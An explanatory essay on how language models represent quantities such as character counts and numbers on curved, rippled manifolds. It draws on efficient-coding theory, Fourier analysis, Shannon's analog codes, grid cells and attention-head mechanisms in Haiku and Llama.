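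The logarithm depends on maximising information. Ganguli and Simoncelli also worked out how to distribute neurons to minimise the squared error that limits discrimination. The density of neurons is then proportional to the square root of the frequency, so a frequency of 1/s gives positions proportional to √s. In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016), they compared both predictions with data on five visual and auditory properties, such as the pitch of a sound and the orientation of an edge. The prediction based on maximising information fitted the data much better.

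It is less clear which goal, if either, applies to a language model. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and how much an error in a number hurts that prediction depends on the text. A model also lacks a neuron's limit on firing rate, though the length of its vectors and interference between features may have a similar effect.

### Integer frequencies and widening responses

To see whether numbers in text meet the condition for logarithmic spacing, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of an integer s was roughly proportional to 1/s^0.77, so a number ten times as large appears about one-sixth as often. If the exponent were 1, it would appear one-tenth as often.

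Cacioli considers this close enough, and writes that Ganguli and Simoncelli's *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (2014) implies approximately logarithmic compression for any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5. But the rule derived above gives a noticeably different spacing for 0.77. The table shows how much of the axis would go to each tenfold increase:

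| Spacing | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Most information, exponent 0.77 | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| Least squared error, exponent 0.77 | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| Even | 1% | 9% | 90% |

With the measured frequencies, the most informative positions are proportional to s^0.23. When Cacioli fitted a power law to the distances between activations, the exponent was about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic. The models therefore appear to compress large numbers more than expected from their frequency in web text. Part of this may be an artefact, since a curve on which distances level off would also favour a fit with strong compression. The link between frequency and spacing is still only a correlation, because nobody has yet changed the frequencies in the training text to see whether the spacing changes.

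Cacioli's other test of efficient coding is hard to interpret. It was meant to check whether precision declines as numbers grow, and the result failed his preregistered criterion. However, he defined precision as 1 divided by the distance between the activations for successive test values. Values are easier to tell apart when their activations are further apart, so his measure falls when precision rises. The gaps between successive test values also vary, from 1 at the low end to 300 at the high end.

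Efficient coding may also explain why Haiku's character-count features respond to wider ranges as the count grows. In the theory, a neuron's range is inversely proportional to the frequency of the values it responds to, and high counts are rarer in text with lines of different widths. In the test text, if each width contributed equally, a count of 10 would occur about twice as often as 50 and about 24 times as often as 140. If frequency were inversely proportional to the count (a 1/s pattern), those ratios would be 5 and 14. The line widths in Haiku's training text would matter more, but they are unknown.

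Accumulating errors could produce the same widening. If the model adds up token lengths and makes an independent error on each, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The ranges would then double between counts of 25 and 100, whereas they would quadruple under efficient coding with a frequency of 1/s. Gurnee and colleagues plot the ranges without fitting a growth rate, but their data could probably distinguish the two explanations. They also suggest that dictionaries of different sizes produce such similar ranges because the start of the line acts as a fixed anchor for the features.

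A curve is still needed even if compression explains the widening. On half a great circle, logarithmic spacing would put counts 1 and 2 about 25 degrees apart but counts 149 and 150 only 0.24 degrees apart, a fifth of the gap that equal angles would give. A ten-character word takes up ten characters whether the line is long or short, so a 5% error is harmless at a count of 20, where it is one character, but at 140 it is seven characters and can easily lead the model to misjudge whether the word fits.

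Compression suits quantities for which a percentage error is acceptable. In Cacioli's comparisons of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama-3 8B needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, with an uncertainty range of 4% to 36%. Only about 38 steps of 20% separate 1 from 1,000. The same model was right 99.9% of the time when both numbers were written in digits, so it can use more precise information when the text contains it.

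### The ratio for latitude, years and counts

The ratio of range to resolution could explain why latitude and dates might lie on straighter lines than character counts, but this depends heavily on which resolution we use. The table compares the smallest difference that seems useful, which is a guess in every row, with the typical error of a linear probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, we calculated the error from the R² that Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech measured.

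| Quantity and model | Range | Useful difference (guess) | Ratio | Probe error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count, Haiku | 150 characters | 1 character | 150 | 4 to 5 characters | 28 to 37 |
| Character count, Llama-3.1-8B | 150 characters | 1 character | 150 | 20 characters | 8 |
| Latitude, largest Llama-2 | 125 degrees | 5 degrees | 25 | 11 degrees | 12 |
| Release dates since 1950, largest Llama-2 | 70 years | 1 year | 70 | 7 years | 10 |

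The probe errors are rough estimates calculated from published R² scores. All except the lower figure for Haiku assume that the values are spread evenly over the range. The latitude row uses the inhabited latitudes, from about 55 degrees south to 70 degrees north, and a score that covers latitude and longitude together.

The guesses support the argument, since character counts have by far the highest ratio and latitude has the lowest, but it would be easy to choose others. A model that uses latitude to predict the climate may only need it to within 10 or 15 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 10. A model that identifies which of two neighbouring towns is further north might need it to within a tenth of a degree, which raises the ratio to 1,250. Exact years matter in many texts, but a model could store the digits of a year separately and use the axis only for the approximate period.

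The probe errors give much weaker support to the idea that an encoding bends when its range is large relative to its resolution. Haiku's character count has the highest ratio of range to error, as expected, but Llama's has the lowest in the table, even though its average activations also follow a curve through about three dimensions. The other open models with high probe scores in Sinii and Balagansky's study have similar errors, about 16 characters for Gemma-2-9B and 17 for Qwen3-8B. If a ratio of 8 were enough to make an encoding bend, latitude and release dates should bend too.

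The representations may well be curved, since high probe scores don't rule out a curve. Probe error may also be a poor measure of resolution on a curve, because a later layer that follows the curve could read the count more accurately than a single direction allows. The latitude probes may get part of their accuracy from information about the country, which would make the resolution of latitude look finer than it is.

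To vary the range while keeping the task the same, researchers could train two small models on the same text, with lines wrapped at up to 40 characters for one and up to 150 for the other, and then compare their curves for counts 1 to 40. Both models would need the same resolution over those counts, but the second would also have to represent 110 more. If a single axis runs out of space as the range grows, the curve through the first 40 counts should bend more tightly in the model trained on longer lines.

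## Available dimensions: how a crowded curve comes to ripple

If one axis is too short for 150 character counts, a model could instead give each count its own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the best arrangement uses fewer dimensions than that but more than one, and that a curve squeezed into a few dimensions has to ripple. Their mathematics explains the ripples well, but they assume the number of dimensions rather than derive it.

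### Between one dimension and 150

If each of 150 counts has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, the counts are equally far apart, so 42 is as easy to tell from 43 as from 142. This uses 150 dimensions, nearly 4% of the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, for a single quantity. Placing all the counts along one direction uses only one dimension but crowds them together.

Complete separation also makes the encoding sensitive to errors in the estimate, as Gurnee and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose the true count is 42 but the model estimates 43. If the directions for 42 and 43 are perpendicular, a later component that detects 42 receives no signal, just as if the estimate had been 142. Haiku's early estimates are typically off by about five characters, so it needs an encoding in which nearby counts have similar representations and distant ones don't.

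### How dropping dimensions produces ringing

Gurnee and colleagues start from the cosine similarities such an encoding should have. They arrange these in a table with a row and a column for each value, where the similarity is 1 on the diagonal and falls to 0 within a few steps of it. To avoid special cases at the ends, they bend the range into a loop, so the last value is next to the first.

With as many dimensions as values, vectors can match this table exactly. To find the best vectors in fewer dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues compute the table's eigenvectors, keep the k with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. The similarity depends only on distance, so the eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, as they were for PCA. These **Fourier modes** fit a whole number of waves around the loop. The eigenvalue of each mode is its strength in the desired pattern. If λ is the eigenvalue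 of the mode with m waves, and the average of all the vectors has been subtracted, the similarity of two values separated by an angle Δ on the loop becomes

$$s(\Delta)=\frac{\lambda_1\cos\Delta+\lambda_2\cos2\Delta+\dots+\lambda_K\cos K\Delta}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_K}.$$

Each mode takes up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so K modes need 2K dimensions.

A similarity pattern that drops quickly and then stays at zero needs fast waves to cancel the slow ones at a distance. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the fast ones are dropped first. Without them, the similarity falls below zero and rises again, which is the ringing in Haiku. This effect is closely related to the Gibbs phenomenon, the oscillation that appears next to a sharp jump when a signal loses its high frequencies.

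In their example, Gurnee and colleagues keep five eigenvectors: a constant, which the formula above leaves out, and the sines and cosines with one and two waves. If the desired peak is very narrow, all five have nearly the same strength, and the similarity is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. It falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.20 on the opposite side of the loop.

### Three modes in six dimensions

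PCA subtracts the average before it finds the components, which removes the constant. Six components then have room for three modes. With equal weights, they give the same six-dimensional curve that kept neighbouring counts 3.9 degrees apart, except that it now runs all the way around the loop:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta\right).$$

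Each of the three pairs of coordinates traces a circle of radius 1/√3. One pair goes around once, another twice and the third three times. The squared speeds of these motions add up to (1 + 4 + 9)/3, so the curve is √(14/3), or about 2.16, times as long as a plain circle of radius 1. With 150 counts on the loop, neighbouring counts are 5.2 degrees apart, compared with 2.4 degrees on the plain circle.

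The similarity of two values is

$$s(\Delta)=\frac{\cos\Delta+\cos2\Delta+\cos3\Delta}{3}=\frac{\cos2\Delta\,(1+2\cos\Delta)}{3}.$$

It reaches zero at 45 degrees and its lowest point, about −0.44, near 74 degrees. It then rises to about 0.02 near 128 degrees and falls again to −0.33 at 180 degrees. On a plain circle, it would fall steadily to −1.

Ringing might seem to measure how much a curve bends, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the desired similarity is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five counts, on a loop of 150. The table shows what happens as more dimensions become available:

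| Dimensions | Share of variance kept | Length, relative to a plain circle | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.1 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 73% | 3.1 | −0.28 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 5.0 | −0.09 |

As dimensions are added, the curve keeps getting longer, but the dips in similarity become shallower. With 30 dimensions, the similarity falls to −0.09 and stays there, so the ringing is practically gone. Ringing is therefore a sign that a curve has fewer dimensions than the desired pattern needs. A curve without ringing can bend more than one with it.

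### The sense in which ripples are optimal

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as an optimal trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable. For the table of similarities, a theorem establishes that among all sets of vectors in k dimensions, those built from the table's top k eigenvectors reproduce it with the smallest total squared error. Applying this result to a language model requires several further assumptions.

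Gurnee and colleagues choose the desired pattern of similarity between counts because it seems useful, though it could also come from the statistics of text. The pattern also determines which waves survive. Slow waves are preferred only because neighbouring counts are meant to be alike. If every count were instead meant to be perpendicular to every other, all the modes would have the same eigenvalue, and waves that go around the loop 20, 41 and 67 times would be as good as the three slowest.

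The squared-error criterion is another assumption. It gives the pair 42 and 43 the same weight as the pair 42 and 120, although confusing 42 with 43 rarely changes where a line should break. It also penalizes a similarity of −0.4 as much as one of +0.4 when the target is zero. Neither choice follows from training a model to predict the next token.

The construction also assumes the number of dimensions. It shows what a curve looks like in six dimensions, but it can't explain why Haiku uses six instead of four or twenty.

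### A hundred points that attract and repel

A simulation by Gurnee and colleagues produces ripples without minimising squared error over a table, so it relaxes one of these assumptions. They place 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and number them around a loop. Each point attracts the six points on each side of it in the numbering, a range that roughly matches the typical error of Haiku's count, and repels all the others. The points move under these forces, with some friction, and the simulation puts them back on the sphere after each small step. They settle into a rippled curve, and the table of their similarities shows two rings.

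Readers can change the settings in Gurnee and colleagues' online version. The curve bends and rings more when the points have more dimensions or each point attracts fewer neighbours, and smooths out when each attracts more. As the number of points grows and the zone of attraction becomes relatively narrower, the curve bends so sharply that it approaches a space-filling curve, which passes arbitrarily close to every point of the surface. The appendix covers only three to eight dimensions, far too few for the ringing to fade as it does in the table above.

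In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball, the same shape that researchers have found for colours, dates and years. The simulation doesn't always produce this curve, because a curve on an ordinary sphere has little room to move past itself and the points can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either widening the zone of attraction until the points form a great circle and then narrowing it, or starting in four dimensions and reducing them to three.

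The simulation shows that ripples can develop gradually and don't depend on one exact formula for the error. It still assumes that neighbours should be close and everything else far apart, and its forces represent training but aren't derived from it.

### The risk of a longer curve

Engineers met the same trade-off long before language models existed. Suppose a sender wants to transmit one number, such as a voltage, using several noisy measurements. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) represents the possible numbers as a line and the transmitted signals as a curve in a space with more dimensions. Noise moves each signal slightly in that space. If the curve is longer, the same displacement corresponds to a smaller change in the number.

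Shannon compared two ways of lengthening the line. In the first, which resembles FM radio, the line follows a circular arc from the first coordinate axis to the second, then another arc to the third, and so on, so its length grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In the second, the line winds back and forth to fill the available space, which makes it much longer but places neighbouring strands close together. Noise above a critical level can then push the signal from one strand to the next, so the receiver picks the wrong part of the line, which badly distorts the message.

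A curve with two modes in four dimensions makes this threshold easy to calculate:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos10\theta,\ \sin10\theta\right).$$

The curve is about 7.1 times as long as a plain circle. But after 36 degrees, the fast pair has completed a full turn and the slow pair has moved only a little, so the curve comes back to within 0.44 of where it was. On a loop of 150 characters, 36 degrees is 15 characters. Noise that pushes an activation just under 0.22 along the curve causes an error of about 0.7 characters, compared with about 5 on a plain circle. A slightly larger push towards the neighbouring strand causes an error of about 15 characters, because the nearest point on the curve is then on that strand.

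The three-mode curve is much safer. It reduces small errors by a factor of 2.16 without bringing the points for distant values too close together. Apart from close neighbours, the nearest points represent values 128 degrees apart, and the distance between them is still 1.4.

Vaishampayan and Costa (2003), in *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control*, made this trade-off precise for two kinds of code, showing that the performance of each depends on the length of its curve and the minimum distance, suitably defined, between the curve's strands. The first kind uses curves that rotate at constant speeds in several planes at once, as do all the examples above. In the second, each coordinate is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, with the whole-number part removed. If the multiplier is 10, the number 0.7352 becomes 0.352 and then 0.52, so later coordinates show finer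 detail but don't show which part of the range the number is in.

Later designs protect against jumps between strands more directly. In *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction*, Taylor, Mishra and colleagues (2023) surround the curve with an insulating tube. In *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013) replace the single curve with a set of curves on a sphere.

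The brain seems to face a similar problem when it represents location. Grid cells, neurons found in rats and other mammals, fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. They form groups, called modules, with different spacings. Like one hand of a clock, each module's activity indicates where the animal is within an interval but not which interval it is in. *Oscillatory neurocomputing with ring attractors* describes such a code as a map from a straight track to a torus, with one circle for each module. Fourier modes with different frequencies have the same structure.

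According to *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, earlier work found that grid cells can represent exponentially more locations than the same number of place cells, which each fire around a single location. That work also had to limit the ratio between successive grid spacings with a "safety factor" to prevent ambiguous positions. The paper also warns that Fisher information, a standard measure of precision, can greatly overstate how well neurons with several firing peaks encode a location. The length of a curve can mislead in the same way, because it measures only how well a code separates nearby values.

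*Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing* found both kinds of error in simulations: precision errors, which misplace the animal slightly, and ambiguity errors, which put it on the wrong part of the track. When noise came only from the neurons' irregular firing, ambiguity errors were fairly rare. But their size grew with the length of the track, so they were typically orders of magnitude larger than precision errors. When the modules also drifted relative to one another, the code became markedly less precise, and enlarging all the spacings together reduced this loss of precision.

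It isn't clear how often Haiku makes ambiguity errors. Its typical error of about five characters is a root-mean-square figure, which could hide a few very large errors. A model that was off by 2 characters in over 99% of cases and by 50 in the rest would have the same root-mean-square error. The full distribution of errors would settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues report only the average. They note that attention can tolerate some ringing because it exponentiates its scores before comparing them, so a weak secondary peak gets little weight compared with the main one.

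### Ripples predicted before they were found

The idea that a network would have to fit a continuous quantity into too few dimensions is older than the work on Haiku. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson described a toy model with a large number of features arranged around a circle. For each example, they pick a random angle θ and a strength m, and the feature at angle φ takes the value

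$$x_\phi=\begin{cases}m\cos\left(\dfrac{\phi-\theta}{\ell}\right) & \text{if } \dfrac{|\phi-\theta|}{\ell}\le\dfrac{\pi}{2},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The length scale ℓ determines how finely the model needs to distinguish positions. If ℓ is 1/3, for example, only features within 30 degrees of θ are active. A small network then has to compress all the features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them.

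Olah and Batson asked why networks so often represent a continuous quantity with a family of separate units. They call the effect "emergent discretization" and suggest that it may be what researchers mean by "features". They describe the results as extremely preliminary, and suspect that at the smallest length scale the discretization may be a failure of training. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah with predicting ripples like Haiku's.

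The toy network ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a feature should be off, the ReLU turns a reconstructed value of −0.4 into the correct output, zero, but leaves +0.4 as an error. Deep dips in similarity are therefore harmless as long as the secondary peaks stay low. The three-mode curve would work well in such a network, since its similarity dips to −0.44 but its secondary peak is only 0.02. An encoding trained with a ReLU could therefore differ from the squared-error solution and still ripple.

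The motivating example was InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google with ten neurons in one layer that detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron prefers one orientation and responds less the further the curve rotates away from it. Together the neurons cover all orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a network to decompose the activations into sparse features, as Gurnee and colleagues later did for Haiku, and found more curve detectors that don't show up in single neurons. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Gorton then observed the predicted ripples in a separate study of these features.

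This is useful support because orientation really is circular, so the loop in the mathematics describes it accurately and isn't just a convenience. Orientation also has nothing to do with text, so line wrapping in documents can't explain the result.

### Sharper counts in later layers

Haiku itself offers a limited test, because its similarity peaks narrow and its secondary peaks rise from layer 0 to layer 3.

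The truncated bell curve behaves in much the same way if the number of dimensions stays at six. With a standard deviation of 14 counts, the similarity dips to −0.33 and recovers only to −0.28 before falling again. With a standard deviation of five, it dips to −0.41 and recovers to about −0.03. The narrower bell curve gives the fast waves more of the weight, which makes the curve longer.

In Haiku, this seems to happen because attention heads refine the estimate. Each important head in layer 0 writes nearly along a single ray, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. The heads in layer 1 can read that first estimate as well as the token lengths. Their individual outputs are already curved, and the sum of those outputs curves more than the sum from layer 0.

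The same calculation helps show whether Haiku's curve is short of dimensions or simply smooth. Six components hold 95% of the variance of its averages. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 counts would also put 95% into six dimensions, but it would barely ring because hardly anything would be left to drop. The clear ringing in Haiku is therefore some evidence for a real shortage of dimensions, though the calculation assumes a bell-shaped pattern on a loop, and the character count has two ends.

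The sharpening in the later layers could come from a narrower desired peak or from more available dimensions, since either makes a curve bend more. Counting the principal components of the averages in each of the four layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Does a wider model bend its curves differently?

The most direct test would be to train models that differ only in the width of the residual stream, say 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, on the same wrapped text and compare their character-count curves. If a shortage of dimensions causes the ripples, the wider models should use more components and have longer curves, and their ringing should eventually fade. If the text alone determines the shape, the curves should look much the same at every width. No published experiment appears to have done this.

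The open models that Sinii and Balagansky studied allow a rough comparison of widths. The first three components hold almost the same share of the variance in Pythia-160m, which has 768 dimensions, as in Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096. The share is much lower in GPT-2, which is as wide as Pythia-160m. Width clearly isn't the main reason the share varies, but the models also differ in training text, depth and how well they track the count, and those differences could easily hide a smaller effect of width.

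Total width may also be the wrong measure of available dimensions, because Haiku's count shares the residual stream with many other features in superposition. A wider model that also represents more features might have no more dimensions available for the count than a narrower one.

Several studies measure curvature but don't answer this question. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found very low local curvature in all layers, around 10⁻⁵ on its measure. This result doesn't conflict with a character-count curve that bends through six dimensions, because the measure describes small neighbourhoods in the whole cloud of activations, and any smooth curve looks flat at a small enough scale. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) varied curvature and width independently, but the width was the number of features in a sparse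 dictionary, from 256 to 4,096. The artificial manifolds always lay in 128 dimensions, with their curvature set in advance.

In the closest comparison, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained small networks with 4 and 100 hidden neurons to sort continuous inputs into classes. When training substantially changed the hidden layer, the network with 100 neurons learned the same low-dimensional projection as the one with 4, with curvature concentrated near the centres of the classes. When training left the hidden layer close to its random starting point, the representation had many dimensions but was mostly flat. Unlike a language model, these networks don't have to fit thousands of other features into the same space, but they show that a network can leave extra width unused if using it doesn't help with the task.

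## What the model computes with the quantity

Extra dimensions are useful only if later layers use them. Modell and colleagues suggest that a model arranges its encodings so that later layers can compute as many functions of a quantity as possible with linear operations. If those layers need only the value, a gentle arc is enough, but other functions require a curve through more dimensions. They call this a working hypothesis, and Haiku's line-breaking circuit supports it at one step but not at another.

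### Reading more than the value itself

Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a function costs nothing extra if a weighted sum already gives it. Let z run from 0 to 1. To make z available in this way, Modell and colleagues place it on an arc such as

$$\left(\sqrt{1-z^2},\ z\right),$$

where the second coordinate is z and the first keeps the length at 1. To make every polynomial up to degree p available, they give each power of z from 0 to p its own coordinate and add one more to keep the length at 1, which takes p + 2 dimensions. For p = 2, the curve could be

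$$\left(\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1+z^2+z^4}{3}},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3},\ \tfrac{z}{\sqrt3},\ \tfrac{z^2}{\sqrt3}\right),$$

and multiplying the last coordinate by √3 gives z².

If the encoding is a straight line, any weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant has the form α + βz. The best approximation to z² of this form is z − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94, so needing z² is only a weak reason to use a curve. The reason is stronger for functions that change direction, such as (z − ½)², whose best straight-line approximation is a constant that explains none of the variance. A layer that can read both z and z² can compute this function exactly, as z² − z + ¼.

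The table gives the R² of the best weighted sum for several functions. The band function is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 elsewhere. The last column uses only the coordinates for z and z².

| Function | Straight line | Arc | z and z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z² | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| (z − ½)² | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Band from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

A narrow band needs many more dimensions. Polynomials of degree 4, which would take six dimensions, explain 53% of its variance, and polynomials of degree 6, which would take eight, explain 70%.

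The arc works well for reading z² because its first coordinate bends with z. When there is noise, the size of the bend matters too. If the second coordinate were z/10, the first would vary only between 1 and 0.995. Reading z² from it would take a weight of about 200, which would multiply the noise by the same amount. With a curve that bends more, z² can be read using smaller weights.

Haiku's character-count features respond to bands of counts, such as 35 to 55. A layer can produce a response that peaks at one count by aligning its weights with the encoding of that count. After normalisation, a straight line covers at most half a great circle. With 150 counts evenly spaced along that half circle, the response falls to half its peak about 50 counts away. On the six-dimensional curve that keeps neighbouring counts 3.9 degrees apart, it falls to half its peak about 16 counts away.

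A model can also pick out a band of values from a straight encoding, though not with a weighted sum alone. Suppose three neurons take z as input and output how far it exceeds 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, or zero if it doesn't. Adding the first and third outputs and subtracting twice the second gives a triangular peak at 0.5 that is zero outside the band. Each band requires three neurons and an extra step, so a curved encoding takes less computation.

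We also can't use the argument to predict how many dimensions a quantity will take up unless we know which functions of it the later layers read. For numbers, these functions don't seem to be low-degree polynomials, since the polynomial Kantamneni and Tegmark tried was a much worse substitute than the helix in addition problems.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The clearest use of a curve is in attention. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a *query* and an earlier token's vector by another to get a *key*. Their inner product determines how strongly the head reads from the earlier token. In Haiku, the current token's vector encodes the character count, and each newline token's vector encodes the width of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare the two and attend to the newline when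 the current line is almost full.

If the query and key each held just one number, their product could not be used to detect that the count is close to the width. Suppose the score is the count times the width. For a width of 50, the score is 2,000 at a count of 40, 2,250 at 45 and 2,500 at 50, and it keeps rising after that. For a width of 100, it is 4,000 at a count of 40, when the line is less than half full, so no single threshold works for both widths. Adding constants to the query and key doesn't help, because for any given width the score is still a straight-line function of the count and can't have a peak.

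A score that peaks when the two are equal is

$$-(i-k)^2 = 2ik - i^2 - k^2.$$

A head can compute this as the inner product of (i, i², 1) and (2k, −1, −k²), so it needs the squares as well as the values. A circle works too. If each character corresponds to an angle ω, and the head rotates the width back by ε characters, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i-k+\varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when the count is ε below the width. With ε = 5, the peak is at 45 for a width of 50 and at 95 for a width of 100, so the same matrices work for every width.

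Haiku's boundary heads do something similar with its more complicated curves. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers for the count and the line width, then compared the directions the classifiers learned. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths were the most similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After a boundary head's matrices transformed the directions, the similarity rose to nearly 1, and the best match for each count was a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

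One boundary head's output isn't enough to tell how much space remains. It changes a lot between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, but it is about the same at 5 as at 17. Two other heads, with different offsets, change most between 10 and 20 and between 5 and 15. Together, the three outputs form a curve with evenly spaced values. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this combined estimate in the "aluminum" prompt with the average for another number of remaining characters, they could change whether Haiku broke the line.

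Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their prompts contained random strings of equal length between backticks, and Llama had to predict where the third string would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing backticks of two long strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, Llama ended the third string at roughly the shorter length. The activations at the closing backticks therefore encode the target length.

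Three heads in layer 18 compare this target with the current position. Their keys for different lengths lie on a curve, and their queries for different positions lie on a similar one. In two heads, queries and keys match best when the position is about equal to the target length, while the third responds earlier. The similarities also show ringing. The heads share the same keys, so their differences must come from their queries. The heads are also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, file hashes and table cells, so Llama appears to use one mechanism to count down in many kinds of text.

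These results show that attention uses the curves, but a comparison requires much less bending than the curve for Haiku's count has. Normalisation bends even a straight line enough, provided the line doesn't pass through the origin. Suppose a model places each value t at (1, t). Normalisation keeps only the angle, and the inner product of two normalised points is the cosine of the angle between them, which peaks when the values are equal. The peak is broad because the whole line covers less than 180 degrees, and it gets broader when the vector also contains a lot of other information. The need for a peak can therefore explain the use of two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the further dimensions to packing in more information, which is again an explanation in terms of resolution.

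### A decision that needs no curve

In its last layers, Haiku makes a second comparison, between the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. In the "aluminum" prompt, 8 characters remain and the word takes up 10, while "tin" would take up only 5. This comparison requires only the sign of the difference, which a weighted sum can provide.

Suppose the characters remaining lie along (1, 0) and the length of the next word along (0, 1). Then "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 5). The weights (1, −1) give −2 for "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and 3 for "tin", which does. The line where the two coordinates are equal separates every word that fits from every word that is too long. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the model would have only their sums, 18 and 13, and could not distinguish a 10-character word with 8 characters remaining from an 8-character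 word with 10 remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in the averages for the two quantities, which curve only moderately and lie in subspaces at right angles. In three principal components of their combinations, a flat plane separates cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't. Applied to individual tokens, the same plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the errors come from Haiku's next-word prediction instead of from the plane. As expected, some features at this stage are active only when the next word would exceed the line, and others only when it would barely fit.

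Both steps compare two quantities, so comparison alone can't explain why only one uses strongly curved encodings. The difference may come from where the quantities are stored. The count and the line width belong to different tokens, and an attention head's score multiplies them. The characters remaining and the next word's length are in the same vector, where a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. The final step also involves values only up to 15, while the earlier one involves values up to 150.

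In principle, Haiku could have used subtraction for both. A head could copy the width from the last newline to the current token, and a later layer could subtract the count from it. The boundary heads show that Haiku uses the curve, but they don't show that a straight line would have failed.

### Adding numbers with angles

Addition doesn't require a curve, because a weighted sum can add two numbers that lie on straight axes. But the answer has to be exact, and an axis with a typical error of a few units would often give 14 or 16 instead of 15. A circle with period 10 makes the last digit much easier to read because it places neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart.

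Adding two numbers on this circle means adding their angles. A model that has only the sines and cosines can do this with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Take 7 + 8. The number 7 is at 252 degrees, with cosine −0.309 and sine −0.951. The number 8 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

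$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=-0.095-0.905=-1,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=-0.294+0.294=0.$$

This is the point at 180 degrees, which stands for 5, the last digit of 15. The numbers 5, 15 and 25 share this point, but a rough estimate from the straight axis and the circle with period 100 is enough to choose between them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add this way, which they call the Clock algorithm. They traced it in most detail in GPT-J, which answers 80.5% of the problems correctly. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, then combine the two helices into a helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18. Later MLPs use that helix to produce the answer.

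"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested these steps by copying activations between problems. Copying the outputs of 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of copying them all. In some layers, replacing the last token's activation with a helix fitted to the sum worked better than replacing it with a fit using 27 principal components, even though the helix has only nine terms. The sum's helix therefore captures information that the model uses, but this test doesn't show that the MLPs compute the four products in the identities. Small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, sometimes use a different method, called Pizza, on the same kind of circles.

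Missing periods may partly explain why the helix did worse than PCA at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The numbers 2 and 12 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but multiplying them by 1.5 gives 3 and 18, which end in different digits. A circle with period 20 would separate 2 and 12, but in the fitted helix only the straight axis and the circle with the longest period do. Division by 5 has the same problem, since 5 and 15 give 1 and 3. Missing periods don't explain the result for x − a = 0, where the answer is a, but the gap between the helix and PCA is small there.

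### Circles that the computation doesn't use

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers to calculate with weekdays and months, even though models place both on circles. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It could have added angles instead, by rotating August's point half a turn.

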